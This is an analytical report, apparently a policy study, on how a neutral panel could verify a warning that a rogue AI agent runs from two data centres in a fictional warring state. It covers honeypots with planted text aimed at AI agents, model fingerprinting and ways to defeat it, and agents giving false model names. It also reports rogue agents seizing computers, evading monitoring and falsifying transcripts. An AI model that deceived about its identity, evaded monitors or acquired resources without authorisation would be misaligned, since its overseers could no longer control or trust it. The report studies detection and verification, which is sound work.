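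These results would be hard to reproduce in Carrow. The researchers trained the classifier on examples from every model it had to identify, and they assumed that an observer could tell where each exchange began and ended. A secret Aldanian model would not be in the training data, so the classifier would attribute its traffic to one of the models it was trained on.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that this kind of analysis requires traffic to be recorded somewhere along its route, and that it gives only a probable answer, without identifying the program or user responsible. An internet provider might also see an agent's visits to websites. According to *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, an agent that fetches a web page produces domain-name lookups and a burst of downloads. People's browsers do too, so this traffic alone would be weak evidence of an AI.

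A model company or internet provider in a neutral country might refuse to give its records to the panel. One person Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily. A neutral government could perhaps compel them to share it, but probably not within a day unless it had prepared the legal powers beforehand.

The bigger problem is that Aldany's military may run its own models, in which case no commercial provider would see anything. Bollinger and colleagues say that an agent running entirely on its operator's hardware leaves almost no external traces. Some of their interviewees took comfort in the weakness of local models. But they were talking about consumer computers, in one case machines costing less than $5,000, and a military data centre can run much larger models.

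The study rates a customer's traffic to a model company as the most reliable trace, but that trace would probably also have been little help in the Hugging Face break-in, the best-documented case so far. OpenAI was running its own models, so an outsider watching for such traffic would presumably have seen nothing unusual. A lack of such traffic from Carrow would therefore be only weak evidence against Westria's warning, and finding some would be only weak evidence for it, since office workers in Carrow may use commercial AI every day.

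### Payments and purchases of computing power

An agent that rents computers has to pay for them, which leaves records with the cloud company and usually with a bank. The panel would need the company's consent or a neutral government's help to see these records. If the agent paid in cryptocurrency, anyone might be able to read the transaction, but most public ledgers identify accounts by number rather than by owner.

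The payments could be very small. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, costing about $75. They also warn that a rogue AI might not pay at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a program belonging to a Modal customer, so any extra charge would have appeared on that customer's bill. An AI in Carrow would be using machines that Aldany had already bought, so payment records would help only if it rented others.

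Chip purchases can at least show whether Westria's story is physically plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified which buildings housed the chips for only 15% of the total. The panel might therefore learn that the operator of the Carrow data centres bought thousands of chips before the war without learning whether it had installed them there.

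### Heat and electricity

AI chips turn a lot of electricity into heat, so large data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

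The panel could buy satellite images without asking Aldany, but it already knows where the buildings are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that infrared images could show whether a data centre is in use, because a working data centre may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day. It also warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI from other computing. The computers in the Carrow buildings also schedule military trains, so the buildings would be warm even if no rogue AI were running there.

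Electricity records are more detailed, but Aldany's power company holds them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that electricity data is easier to share than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. That may be true between treaty partners, but a country at war has good reason to hide how much power its military sites use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power use may help show whether a data centre is developing AI models or running finished ones. Power use would not show whether anyone had authorised the work.

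The rogue AI might also use too little power to notice. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, a model running on 72 chips would use about 72 kilowatts, less than 1% of the load of a 10-megawatt building.

Physical evidence could disprove Westria's claim more easily than confirm it. If one of the buildings turned out to be an unpowered warehouse, the claim would be in serious doubt. Satellites could also help after the panel had finished its work. If Aldany agreed to the 48-hour shutdown, infrared images might show both buildings cooling, and the neutral body could tell Westria so without sending anyone inside. A partial shutdown would be much harder to confirm this way.

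### If the AI spreads to other countries

An AI that copied itself to machines in neutral countries would leave the panel much better evidence. A hosting company there could preserve the disks, connection logs and payment records, and the owner of a hijacked machine would probably want to help. If the AI had copied its weights, the panel might even be able to study the model itself. If it had copied only the agent program, that program would have to contact a model elsewhere, and the panel might trace the traffic to a commercial provider or back to Carrow.

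The choice of victims could also help outsiders judge whether an attack was authorised, which is otherwise hard to tell. An Aldanian commander might order an attack through foreign machines but would have little reason to attack companies in a friendly country.

In the earlier example of 1,000 warnings, the internet provider's records left 40 cases of a rogue AI, 152 of deliberate agents and 38 of fabrication. Suppose the panel then finds copies attacking companies in a country friendly to Aldany. If such attacks would be found in 40% of the rogue cases, 10% of the deliberate ones and 5% of the fabricated ones, about 16, 15 and 2 cases remain. The probability that the AI is rogue rises from 17% to about 48%. These percentages are invented, and there are too few real cases to measure them, but the example shows that outsiders can learn something about whether the AI's actions were authorised.

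This evidence would improve as the AI spread, but by the time the panel had several foreign copies to examine, switching off two buildings in Carrow might no longer stop the AI.

### What warning level could outsiders establish?

There is no agreed point at which a loss of control becomes an emergency, but in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5. They depend on seven indicators, which are behaviours to watch for:

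- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the operator's
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

The institute calls a documented case of one of these behaviours an "indication". The table shows the institute's main criteria for each level and what outside evidence could add in the Carrow case. "Real use" means use outside research and testing.

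| Level | Main criteria | What outside evidence could show |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | Published incidents already rule this out for AI in general |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Little, since a break-in would already be outside a test |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | That break-ins happened, but not that they were unauthorised |
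| 3, high | Similar incidents in different settings, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication | A pattern across several victims or foreign copies |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm, or a system that undermines its safeguards | The harm and its extent, but rarely the concealment or the state of the safeguards |
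| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale, or a system pursuing its own aims with cascading effects | The harm, and perhaps activity that continues after a shutdown |

Strictly speaking, outside evidence alone could not place the Carrow case above level 0, because the indications must come from an AI that is departing from its operator's wishes. If Aldany had ordered the attacks, they would be acts of war and outside the scale.

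The panel could, however, make a conditional finding, such as "if nobody in Aldany authorised these agents, this is at least a Level 2 event". This would be more honest than an unconditional rating, and Aldany's general staff could check the condition privately without admitting anything to Westria.

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. It relied on inside evidence published by Hugging Face and the organisations that had run the agents. Even with that evidence, it could not tell who else had been affected or exactly what instructions the agents had received.

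The choice of level could also be disputed. The institute's criteria for Level 3 include two indicators in the same system, and it found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the most serious AISI case. It chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. That judgement is defensible, but Westria could cite the Level 3 criterion and Aldany the August rating. A panel using the scale would do better to state which criteria it had confirmed than to give only a number.

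## Experiments on recognising AI agents from their behaviour and text

Westria's warning starts from the claim that an AI is acting. To judge this claim, the panel would look at what the intruder typed, how quickly it typed and how it reacted to what it found. Hugging Face correctly recognised an AI from logs of such behaviour in July 2026, but one success is not enough to estimate how often the method fails. Controlled experiments can measure the failure rate because the experimenters know which visitors are agents.

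### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what intruders do to it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to one, so almost every visitor is an attacker or an automatic scanner. It is harder to tell which visitors are AI agents.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put decoys at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them tempting names, including one that resembled a defence ministry's site. They used two tests to recognise AI agents. First, they added a note to the login message and the output of common commands, asking language models to type a strange command. This helped separate AI agents from other visitors because scripts can't interpret such a note and people are unlikely to follow it. The second test was response speed, since AI agents that the researchers had built usually answered within 1.7 seconds,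 while a person needs longer to read and type.

The tests only work together. A fast reply rules out a person but not a script, because most ordinary scripts also answer within 1.7 seconds. People also sometimes obey planted text. In one session the intruder followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought the intruder was probably human.

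In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. An early count in *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the project's own summary, lists only one intruder that passed both tests. By December 2025, the public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 possible agents and three that had passed both tests. A 2026 report on detecting AI attackers by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues gives the same counts, 14 possible agents and three that passed both tests, after more than 21 million attempts.

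Even if all 14 were mistakes, the planted text caused a false alarm less than once in a million attempts. But nobody knows how many agents the decoys missed, since an agent that ignored the text would look like a script. The decoys were also ordinary public servers, which a state's best agents have little reason to attack.

Newer models are more suspicious of planted text. In *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), five models attacked decoy servers whose planted text asked for the model's name. No agent gave its own name in any of the 30 runs. In all 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent recognised the text as a manipulation attempt, and in 12 of them it also concluded that the server was a trap. The agents did send 27 replies, some empty and some with false names, so the text could still have exposed them as AI. But it also alerted them, and one advised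 its operator to report the server as a trap.

### Telling agents from people and scripts

Other researchers look for differences in ordinary behaviour, a method that does not alert the agent. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of AI agent. Some of the scripts posed as people or agents. They trained four classifiers on two of three shopping tasks and tested them on the third, repeating the process until each task had been the test once.

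Scripts made 360 of the test visits. Two classifiers never mistook a script for an agent, while the other two did so 47 and 46 times, a false-positive rate of about 13%. All of these errors came from one of the three tasks, where the rate was therefore almost 40%. A panel that took its error rate from either of the other tasks would have expected no false alarms.

None of the classifiers mistook a person for an agent, but the test included only 24 visits by four people. Even if those visits were independent, a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would get all 24 right about one time in twelve.

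The results also cast doubt on speed as a test. The typical gap between page requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripts. Reworr and Volkov had timed typed commands, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an agent that reasons before acting can be slower than a person. Palisade's count of three confirmed agents may therefore be too low. Operators can also slow their agents down on purpose.

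*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven commercial and open-source browsing agents, with 1,000 trials each, against 56 students. The agents were recognisable because they pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while a commercial service from Cloudflare detected one. But an intruder in a power company's servers usually types commands, so there are no mouse movements to observe. Some agents also already hide these signs. Staufer and colleagues (2026), cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, found that 6 of 30 web agents imitated human traffic.

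### A 1% error rate and a million connections

When AI agents are rare, a test that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose a Westrian electricity company receives a million connections, ten of them from AI agents. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 of the other 999,990. Even if it also flagged all ten agents, only 10 of the roughly 10,010 flagged connections, or about 0.1%, would be from AI agents.

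The test is still useful because it raises the chance that a flagged connection is an agent from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. A second test with the same error rate would leave about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real agents, and a third would leave one. But further tests help this much only if they produce different errors. If the first test wrongly flags fast scripts, a second test based on speed will wrongly flag most of them again. With the 13% error rate that Xu and Li found for two of their classifiers, the first test alone would produce about 130,000 false alarms.

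Security teams know this problem well. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that false alarms can reach 99% in the centres where analysts watch company networks.

The panel would be in a better position because it would examine three known break-ins instead of a million connections. If it put the chance of an AI intruder at 50% beforehand, and its test detected 90% of AI agents with a false positive rate of 1%, a positive result would raise that chance to about 99%.

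That calculation fails if Westria chose the break-ins because they looked like the work of an AI. If its analysts had searched a million connections for agent-like behaviour and submitted the three best examples, those examples would pass a similar test whether or not an AI was responsible. The panel should therefore ask how Westria selected its evidence and request the companies' complete logs for the period.

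### Recognising the model

Identifying the model behind an agent, often called fingerprinting, is a separate task. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) does this by asking the model a few carefully chosen questions. The panel cannot question an intruder this way, so experiments based on an agent's actions are more relevant. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' clicks, key presses and timing on shopping and reference sites. *Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026), which *Say Shibboleth* summarises, used the commands that agents typed on a decoy server.

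*Say Shibboleth* used decoys that demand information before handing over anything valuable. One holds access keys for electricity substations. To get them, the caller has to name its model and write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change. An agent seeking the keys has a reason to comply, and each model words and organises its text differently.

| Experiment | What the observer sees | Models to choose from | Result |
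|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMmap* | Answers to eight chosen questions | 42 | Over 95% correct |
| *Trace* | Commands typed on a decoy | 7 | 98% correct |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Clicks, key presses and timing | 14 | Scores from 45% to 96%, depending on the model and task |
| *Say Shibboleth*, names and writing | Declared names and required texts | 15 | 90 to 92% correct |
| *Say Shibboleth*, writing only | Required texts | 15 | 45 to 54% correct |

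The scores that Lugoloobi and colleagues report combine missed cases and false matches, so they are not percentages of correct answers. *Trace* looks the most useful for Westria's logs, which may contain typed commands, but it tested only one model from each family in a single scenario.

Most of the accuracy in *Say Shibboleth* comes from agents naming their own models, but 7,854 of the 16,925 names they gave belonged to other models. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point gave the name of the same retired version of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers got good results by discarding the names of retired models and placeholders, then taking the first plausible name that remained. An Aldanian officer who found "Claude" in an intruder's messages might wrongly conclude that an American company's model was attacking.

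An operator can also tell its agents to lie about which model they are. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The classifier still identified the right model from its writing 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. This test was easier than the one in the table, because the classifier had already seen the same models doing the same task. The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if they have writing samples from that model, a rule that raised overall accuracy to 79%. However, all the false names in the experiment belonged to models they had no samples from. An operator could defeat the rule by choosing the name of a model they do have samples from.

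The harness, the software that runs a model's commands and passes back the results, also leaves traces. One decoy leaks three passwords and keys in different formats. Certain harnesses partly hide some of these before the model reads them, so the decoy records which one the agent uses. It also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits before it times out. With these and similar tricks, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

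But the harness can also make the model harder to recognise. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on agents in one harness and tested it on the same models in another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses restored accuracy to between 74% and 81%. Identification from writing samples in *Say Shibboleth* was less sensitive to the harness, losing at most four percentage points when the harness was unfamiliar.

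Aldany's military might well use a model that outsiders have never seen, or a public one that it has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could at least detect that a model was new to it. On their measure, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Most models scored only somewhat above 0.6, and one scored 0.38 because the classifier rated its behaviour as more familiar than that of the models it had been trained on.

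Their sample also included UI-TARS, a fine-tuned version of the public model Qwen2.5-VL. The classifier recognised it well, scoring 92% on one task, but had trained on examples of UI-TARS. Tracing an unfamiliar fine-tuned model back to its parent is harder, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that this remains difficult without access to the weights. *AgentTrace* (2026) aims to detect agents that run a different model from the one they claim to run, but the tester has to give the agent its task, which the panel could not do.

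The panel could still use decoys if the attacks were continuing. It could put some on a neutral company's network or, with permission, on a Westrian one, and collect evidence that Westria had never handled. A first trial of the *Say Shibboleth* decoys on the open internet has caught some real attackers, including one that the decoy identified as DeepSeek-V4.1. But the decoys would have to be ready before the crisis, and the agents in Carrow might not visit them within a day.

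### What a match would prove

Suppose the intruder's writing matches an open-weight model that Aldany's army is known to use. Based on the *Say Shibboleth* results for writing alone, such a match is on average at least 11 times as likely if the intruder runs that model as if it runs one of the other 14 models. The match is weaker evidence when the alternative is a close relative of that model.

Identifying an open-weight model gives only limited evidence of who ran it, because anyone can download it, including Westria's intelligence service. If Aldany's agents always ran this model and a third of other possible attackers did too, even a certain match would only triple the odds that the agents were Aldany's. A match to a model that only Aldany had would be much stronger evidence, but the panel would need samples of that model's output for comparison, and Aldany is unlikely to supply them.

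A match is also not evidence of whether anyone gave an order. The same model in the same building would produce the same match whether an officer had sent it to attack or it had escaped, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1.

Knowing which model was involved might help indirectly if the panel could obtain a copy and test it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on their tendency to pursue unintended goals, their ability to do harm and their skill at evading monitoring. The scores correlated strongly (0.84, where 1 is perfect) with how often the models misbehaved undetected in 400 simulated cases. A bad record would make an accident in Carrow somewhat more believable, but a commander can also order an unreliable model to attack.

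### Signs that nobody gave the order

Distinguishing agents under human control from those outside it is an "important, unsolved challenge", according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The panel might hope to find clues in the agents' behaviour, such as aimlessness, excessive effort or damage to their owner's interests.

Aimlessness is the weakest clue because it depends on what the observer knows about the agents' aim. The agents that searched Hugging Face for material about a test would have looked aimless to anyone who didn't know about the test. A state's agents could look just as aimless while mapping a network for a later attack, or after misunderstanding their orders.

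Excessive effort seems more promising, and Bollinger and colleagues rated it highly among the traces of a rogue AI. But agents also overdo tasks that people have given them. In one *Say Shibboleth* run, an agent based on the model Grok-4.6 had orders to attack a decoy that required it to name its model. It gave its true name early on, then kept trying others. It made 123 connection attempts in total, using 41 different names, some of them written in several ways. The agent was following orders, but a victim might have thought it was malfunctioning or out of control.

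Seizing extra computers can mislead investigators in the same way. Huang and colleagues count the unauthorised pursuit of power as a sign of danger, but note that a model may pursue it to complete its assigned task. Agents might also seize computers because their commander ordered them to.

Such a clue would add little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Setting fabrication aside, the earlier calculation left 40 cases of a rogue AI and 152 of deliberate agents, so the AI was rogue in 21% of them. If excessive effort appears in 90% of the rogue cases and 80% of the deliberate ones, finding it raises that figure to only 23%.

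Damage to the owner's own interests is better evidence. If the agents in Carrow disrupted Aldany's military trains, few people would believe that Aldany had ordered it. But agents under orders can damage their own side by mistake, and a state can accept a small loss to make a deliberate attack look like an accident. Aldany could have its agents break into an unimportant Aldanian company along with the Westrian ones. The panel should therefore give more weight to damage that seriously harms the owner. Stopping military trains for a day in wartime would hurt Aldany far more than a break-in at a small company.

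Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that timing can instead point to human involvement, since an agent that pauses at important decisions may be waiting for a person to review its work. But agents also pause when a model is slow or when they are waiting for one another, and an agent that never pauses may still be under human control. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude Code, AI did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, so investigators could have watched the AI for long periods without seeing any sign of the people who had ordered the campaign.

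All these clues would become less reliable if neutral panels started using them. A state that knew a panel treated clumsiness as a sign of an accident could tell its agents to be clumsy.

Aldany has better tests available. Software such as *AgentTracer* (2026) examines an agent's logs to find out whether an action came from the user's request or from hostile text the agent read along the way. Aldany could also place decoy files in parts of its own networks that none of its agents has permission to enter. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that any agent opening such a file is exceeding its authority by definition, however it works. But the staff who place the files would need to know about every agent Aldany runs, and the country's intelligence service may not have told them about the agents it operates.

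## Showing that the evidence is genuine without revealing secret sources

The panel can recognise an AI from its behaviour only if the records of that behaviour are genuine, and nearly all its evidence comes from Westria. Westria could invent logs, alter real ones or submit only those that support its story. It could also unknowingly pass on false evidence, because intruders sometimes plant misleading clues and AI agents have falsified their own transcripts. Expertise is only a partial defence, since false evidence has deceived neutral inquiries in earlier wars, and in 2018 hackers forged a clue that only a specialist would have looked for.

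### A false trail at the 2018 Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It deleted backups and wiped files across the networks it reached. Security companies examined it and reached different conclusions about its origin. SecurityWeek reports that Intezer, which specialises in recognising reused code, found links to China, while Kaspersky found an apparent link to North Korea and other signs of a group widely believed to work for Russia. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) named no culprit and suggested that the odd mixture of borrowed code might be meant to confuse researchers.

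The most striking clue pointed to North Korea. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden block, called the Rich header, into most programs they build. The block lists the tools the programmer used, their versions and how many components each produced. Microsoft has never documented it, so few people know it is there. The header in the Olympic malware was identical to one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. This implied that the same people had built both programs on the same system.

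The analysts then checked whether the header matched the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the program referred to a system file that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. A program built from the same code with the 2010 tools has a completely different header. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware.

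The analysts also found a second version of the malware, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built it less than two hours after hitting hotels in Pyeongchang. This version's header appeared genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still left open who was responsible. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

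The panel could use both methods that exposed this forgery. It could check each part of Westria's file against the rest and look for copies of the same material that someone else had received by another route. But Kaspersky had advantages the panel would lack, including administrator access to a server in one of the hotels. The forgers' carelessness also helped Kaspersky.

Westria might not need to forge much. It could run a real AI agent against a copy of an electricity company's systems, record the break-in and change only the addresses. The logs would then contain the agent's real commands, pauses and recoveries from mistakes. Every test for recognising an AI would correctly detect one, even though the warning was false.

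### Custody, dated hashes and second opinions

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence from its collection to its analysis. If the record is complete, the panel can rule out a substitution, or at least knows whom to question about it. But the record starts only when somebody collects the evidence. If a Westrian ministry collected the logs from the electricity companies and kept them for two days before sending them to the embassy, the chain would protect the evidence only after the time when tampering was most likely. The panel should therefore ask to copy the disks at the companies itself, or send a specialist from a neutral country who is already in Westria.

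A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, can show that the file has not changed since a certain date. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If a company deposits the hash of a log with a neutral institution on Monday and hands over the log on Friday, the panel can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had this file on Monday.

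The file could already have been false on Monday, so the date of the deposit matters a great deal. A hash deposited after Westria decided to issue its warning proves very little. Ideally, electricity companies would deposit hashes of all their logs every hour, starting in peacetime. A forger would then have to plan the deception before the break-in supposedly happened. The deposits would reveal no secrets, because nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash.

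Westria could also cheat by depositing the hashes of ten different versions of a log and later revealing only the most convenient one. The neutral institution should therefore accept one deposit per company per hour, and the panel should treat a gap in the series as a warning sign.

Split samples protect against mistakes and bias in the analysis. Investigators divide a physical sample, such as soil, among several laboratories that work separately. Digital evidence is easier to share because every laboratory can have an exact copy. The panel could also mix in unlabelled logs of its own, some from human intruders and some from staged attacks by AI agents. If a laboratory mistook the human intruders for agents, the panel would have less reason to trust its analysis of Westria's logs.

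Agreement among laboratories is most informative when they use different methods. If they all analyze the logs with the same AI model, they may all make the same error. Even perfect agreement would show only that the logs look like the work of an AI, and logs from a staged attack would look that way too.

Records from operators in third countries are harder for Westria to fake, because it would have to deceive or corrupt the operator as well. The panel should ask for all records from a period of several days without saying which connections it cares about, so that nobody at the operator can tailor the answer. It can then compare the times, addresses and amount of data sent with Westria's logs. Many operators keep only a small sample of their traffic, so one missing connection would mean little. But if an operator records one packet in every thousand and Westria's logs show a million packets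 crossing that operator's network, about a thousand of them should be in the operator's records, and finding none would be very strong evidence of forgery.

The table shows which kinds of deception each safeguard could expose.

| Safeguard | Westria altered a real log | Westria invented the log | An intruder planted false clues | Westria secretly runs the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Only after collection | No | No | No |
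| Dated hash | Yes, if the deposit came first | Only if the forger had not planned ahead | No | No |
| Split samples | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Third-country records | Yes, for traffic the operator carried | Yes, for traffic the operator carried | Rarely | No |

The last column is a serious problem. If Westria had broken into the Carrow data centres and started the agents itself, its logs would be authentic and the operators' records would match them.

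### Predicting what the AI will do next

Westria could offer more convincing proof by predicting the agents' behaviour. It might write that the agents will try a particular stolen password on a particular kind of server between six o'clock and midnight. It would add a long random number to the message and give the panel only a hash of the result. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the prediction and checking the guess against the hash. After midnight, Westria would reveal the message, and the panel would compare it with what its own sensors had recorded. The sensors could be decoy servers or internet provider equipment in a neutral country.

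The prediction has to be specific enough that a lucky guess is unlikely. "The agents will scan for weak passwords" would be too general, because many intruders do that. If the panel had 1,000 decoys, Westria would have only a one in 1,000 chance of correctly guessing which one the agents would attack first. The panel would also have to count failed predictions, or Westria could submit hundreds and reveal only the ones that came true.

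A series of correct predictions would show that the agents exist and that Westria knows about them, which would practically rule out an invented story. But a state that controlled the agents could pass this test even more easily, by ordering them to do what it had predicted.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The earlier set of 1,000 warnings contained 50 cases of a rogue AI, 190 of agents deployed deliberately by Aldania and 760 of fabrication. Suppose that in 60 of the fabrications Westria had planted agents in Carrow and was controlling them, and that the other 700 involved no agents. Suppose also that Westria passes the prediction test in 60% of cases where it is only watching the agents, 90% where it controls them and 0.1% where they do not exist.

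The remaining cases would be about 30 of a rogue AI, 114 of deliberate Aldanian agents, 54 of Westrian agents and one lucky guess. The probability of a rogue AI would rise from 5% to 15%, but the probability that Westria was running the agents would rise more, from 6% to 27%.

The panel could make the test harder by choosing the circumstances after Westria had made its predictions. Westria might have to state how the agents would react to each of twenty decoys before the panel switched on one at random. This would defeat a performance that Westria had fully arranged in advance, but not one it could adjust with a quick message to its agents. A perfect score might look suspicious, since somebody who is merely watching a rogue AI should sometimes be wrong, but Westria could avoid this by making a few deliberate mistakes.

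### The disclosure dilemma

Accurate predictions would also reveal that Westria can watch the agents closely, and Aldany would start searching its networks for the monitoring tools.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this kind of problem a disclosure dilemma. A state faces one when it would gain from revealing what it knows about another state's conduct but would be harmed when others adapted to the revelation. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from the photographs what the drones could see, and sent people back to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA complained that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

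A state can try to avoid the dilemma by publishing its conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson argue that this usually fails because the details make the claim believable. The state has an interest in the outcome, so an audience that cannot see how the state knows something will suspect manipulation. Westria has this problem because it named the two buildings without explanation.

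Carnegie and Carson's solution is to give the secret material to an international body that can protect it, check it and publish only its conclusions. The body needs secure storage, strict rules about who may see what, and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement. Carnegie and Carson find that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for keeping sensitive information confidential. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed one, and the United States then gave the tribunal intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

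The most relevant evidence concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons. In the book chapter *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) find that states shared more intelligence with the agency after it got better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency also changed in other ways over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to better secrecy. But the increase in sharing is what one would expect if fear of exposure had been holding states back.

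Protection does not have to be perfect. One official admitted in an interview that member states assumed a few countries known for espionage could get into some of the organisation's systems. States kept using those systems because the systems still kept the information from everyone else. Westria would be less willing to accept this if Aldany were one of the countries that could get in.

Unlike the states in most of these cases, Westria has to convince the accused state, Aldany. A state that gives intelligence to the IAEA generally wants to convince other governments while hiding its source from the accused. Westria can show the panel everything, but the panel can then tell Aldany only that it has seen convincing evidence, and Aldany has to take this on trust.

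Even that statement could expose the source. If the panel issued a confident finding when public records and third-country logs could support only a cautious one, Aldany could infer that Westria had shown the panel something secret. The panel is also an ad hoc group of six people with no secure building, no tested procedures and no record of keeping belligerents' secrets.

The IAEA can also check a tip by inspecting the site. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes a useful division of labour in which intelligence agencies find the first signs of hidden activity and international inspectors, whom states accept as legitimate, investigate on site. The panel could not check Westria's intelligence this way because it may not enter the Carrow buildings.

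A state can refuse inspectors entry for years. The IAEA, with help from member states, investigated three sites in Syria and began asking for access in 2008, but Syria was still refusing three years later (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). When information about one of the sites appeared in the press, the Endowment, a think tank, suggested that somebody might have leaked it to give the agency a public source to cite in its questions.

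Westria could similarly use its secret intelligence to tell the panel where to look, rather than ask the panel to rely on it as evidence. It might privately name a server that the agents were using in a neutral country. The panel would then ask the server's owner for the logs and publish a finding based on them. Aldany could check the logs for itself, and Westria would not have to explain how it knew about the server. Aldany might still wonder why the panel had picked that server out of millions, so the panel should also request records from several other servers.

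Selective disclosure would remain a problem, because Westria would decide which servers to tell the panel about. Carnegie and Carson accept that confidential channels give well-informed states this influence. Some governments object to such channels altogether. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports a warning that states could misuse the supply of intelligence to the IAEA and undermine its independence. It also notes that Russia's governor at the agency raised similar concerns in 2014.

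Westria may also have less to lose by revealing its sources than it first appears. Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm if the source is about to become useless anyway. Westria is asking Aldany to switch off the buildings where its monitoring tools may be running, and Aldany's engineers would probably inspect the machines before restarting them. If Westria sincerely wants the shutdown, it should expect to lose some of this access whatever it tells the panel. Westria would have a stronger reason to stay silent if it had tools of the same design elsewhere in Aldany.

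### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

Cryptography seems to offer a solution, because it lets people prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace these zero-knowledge proofs to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Glaser, Barak and Goldston give an example with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

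Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them, confirming that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, which Bob has not counted.
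4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, he accepts that the bags were equal too.

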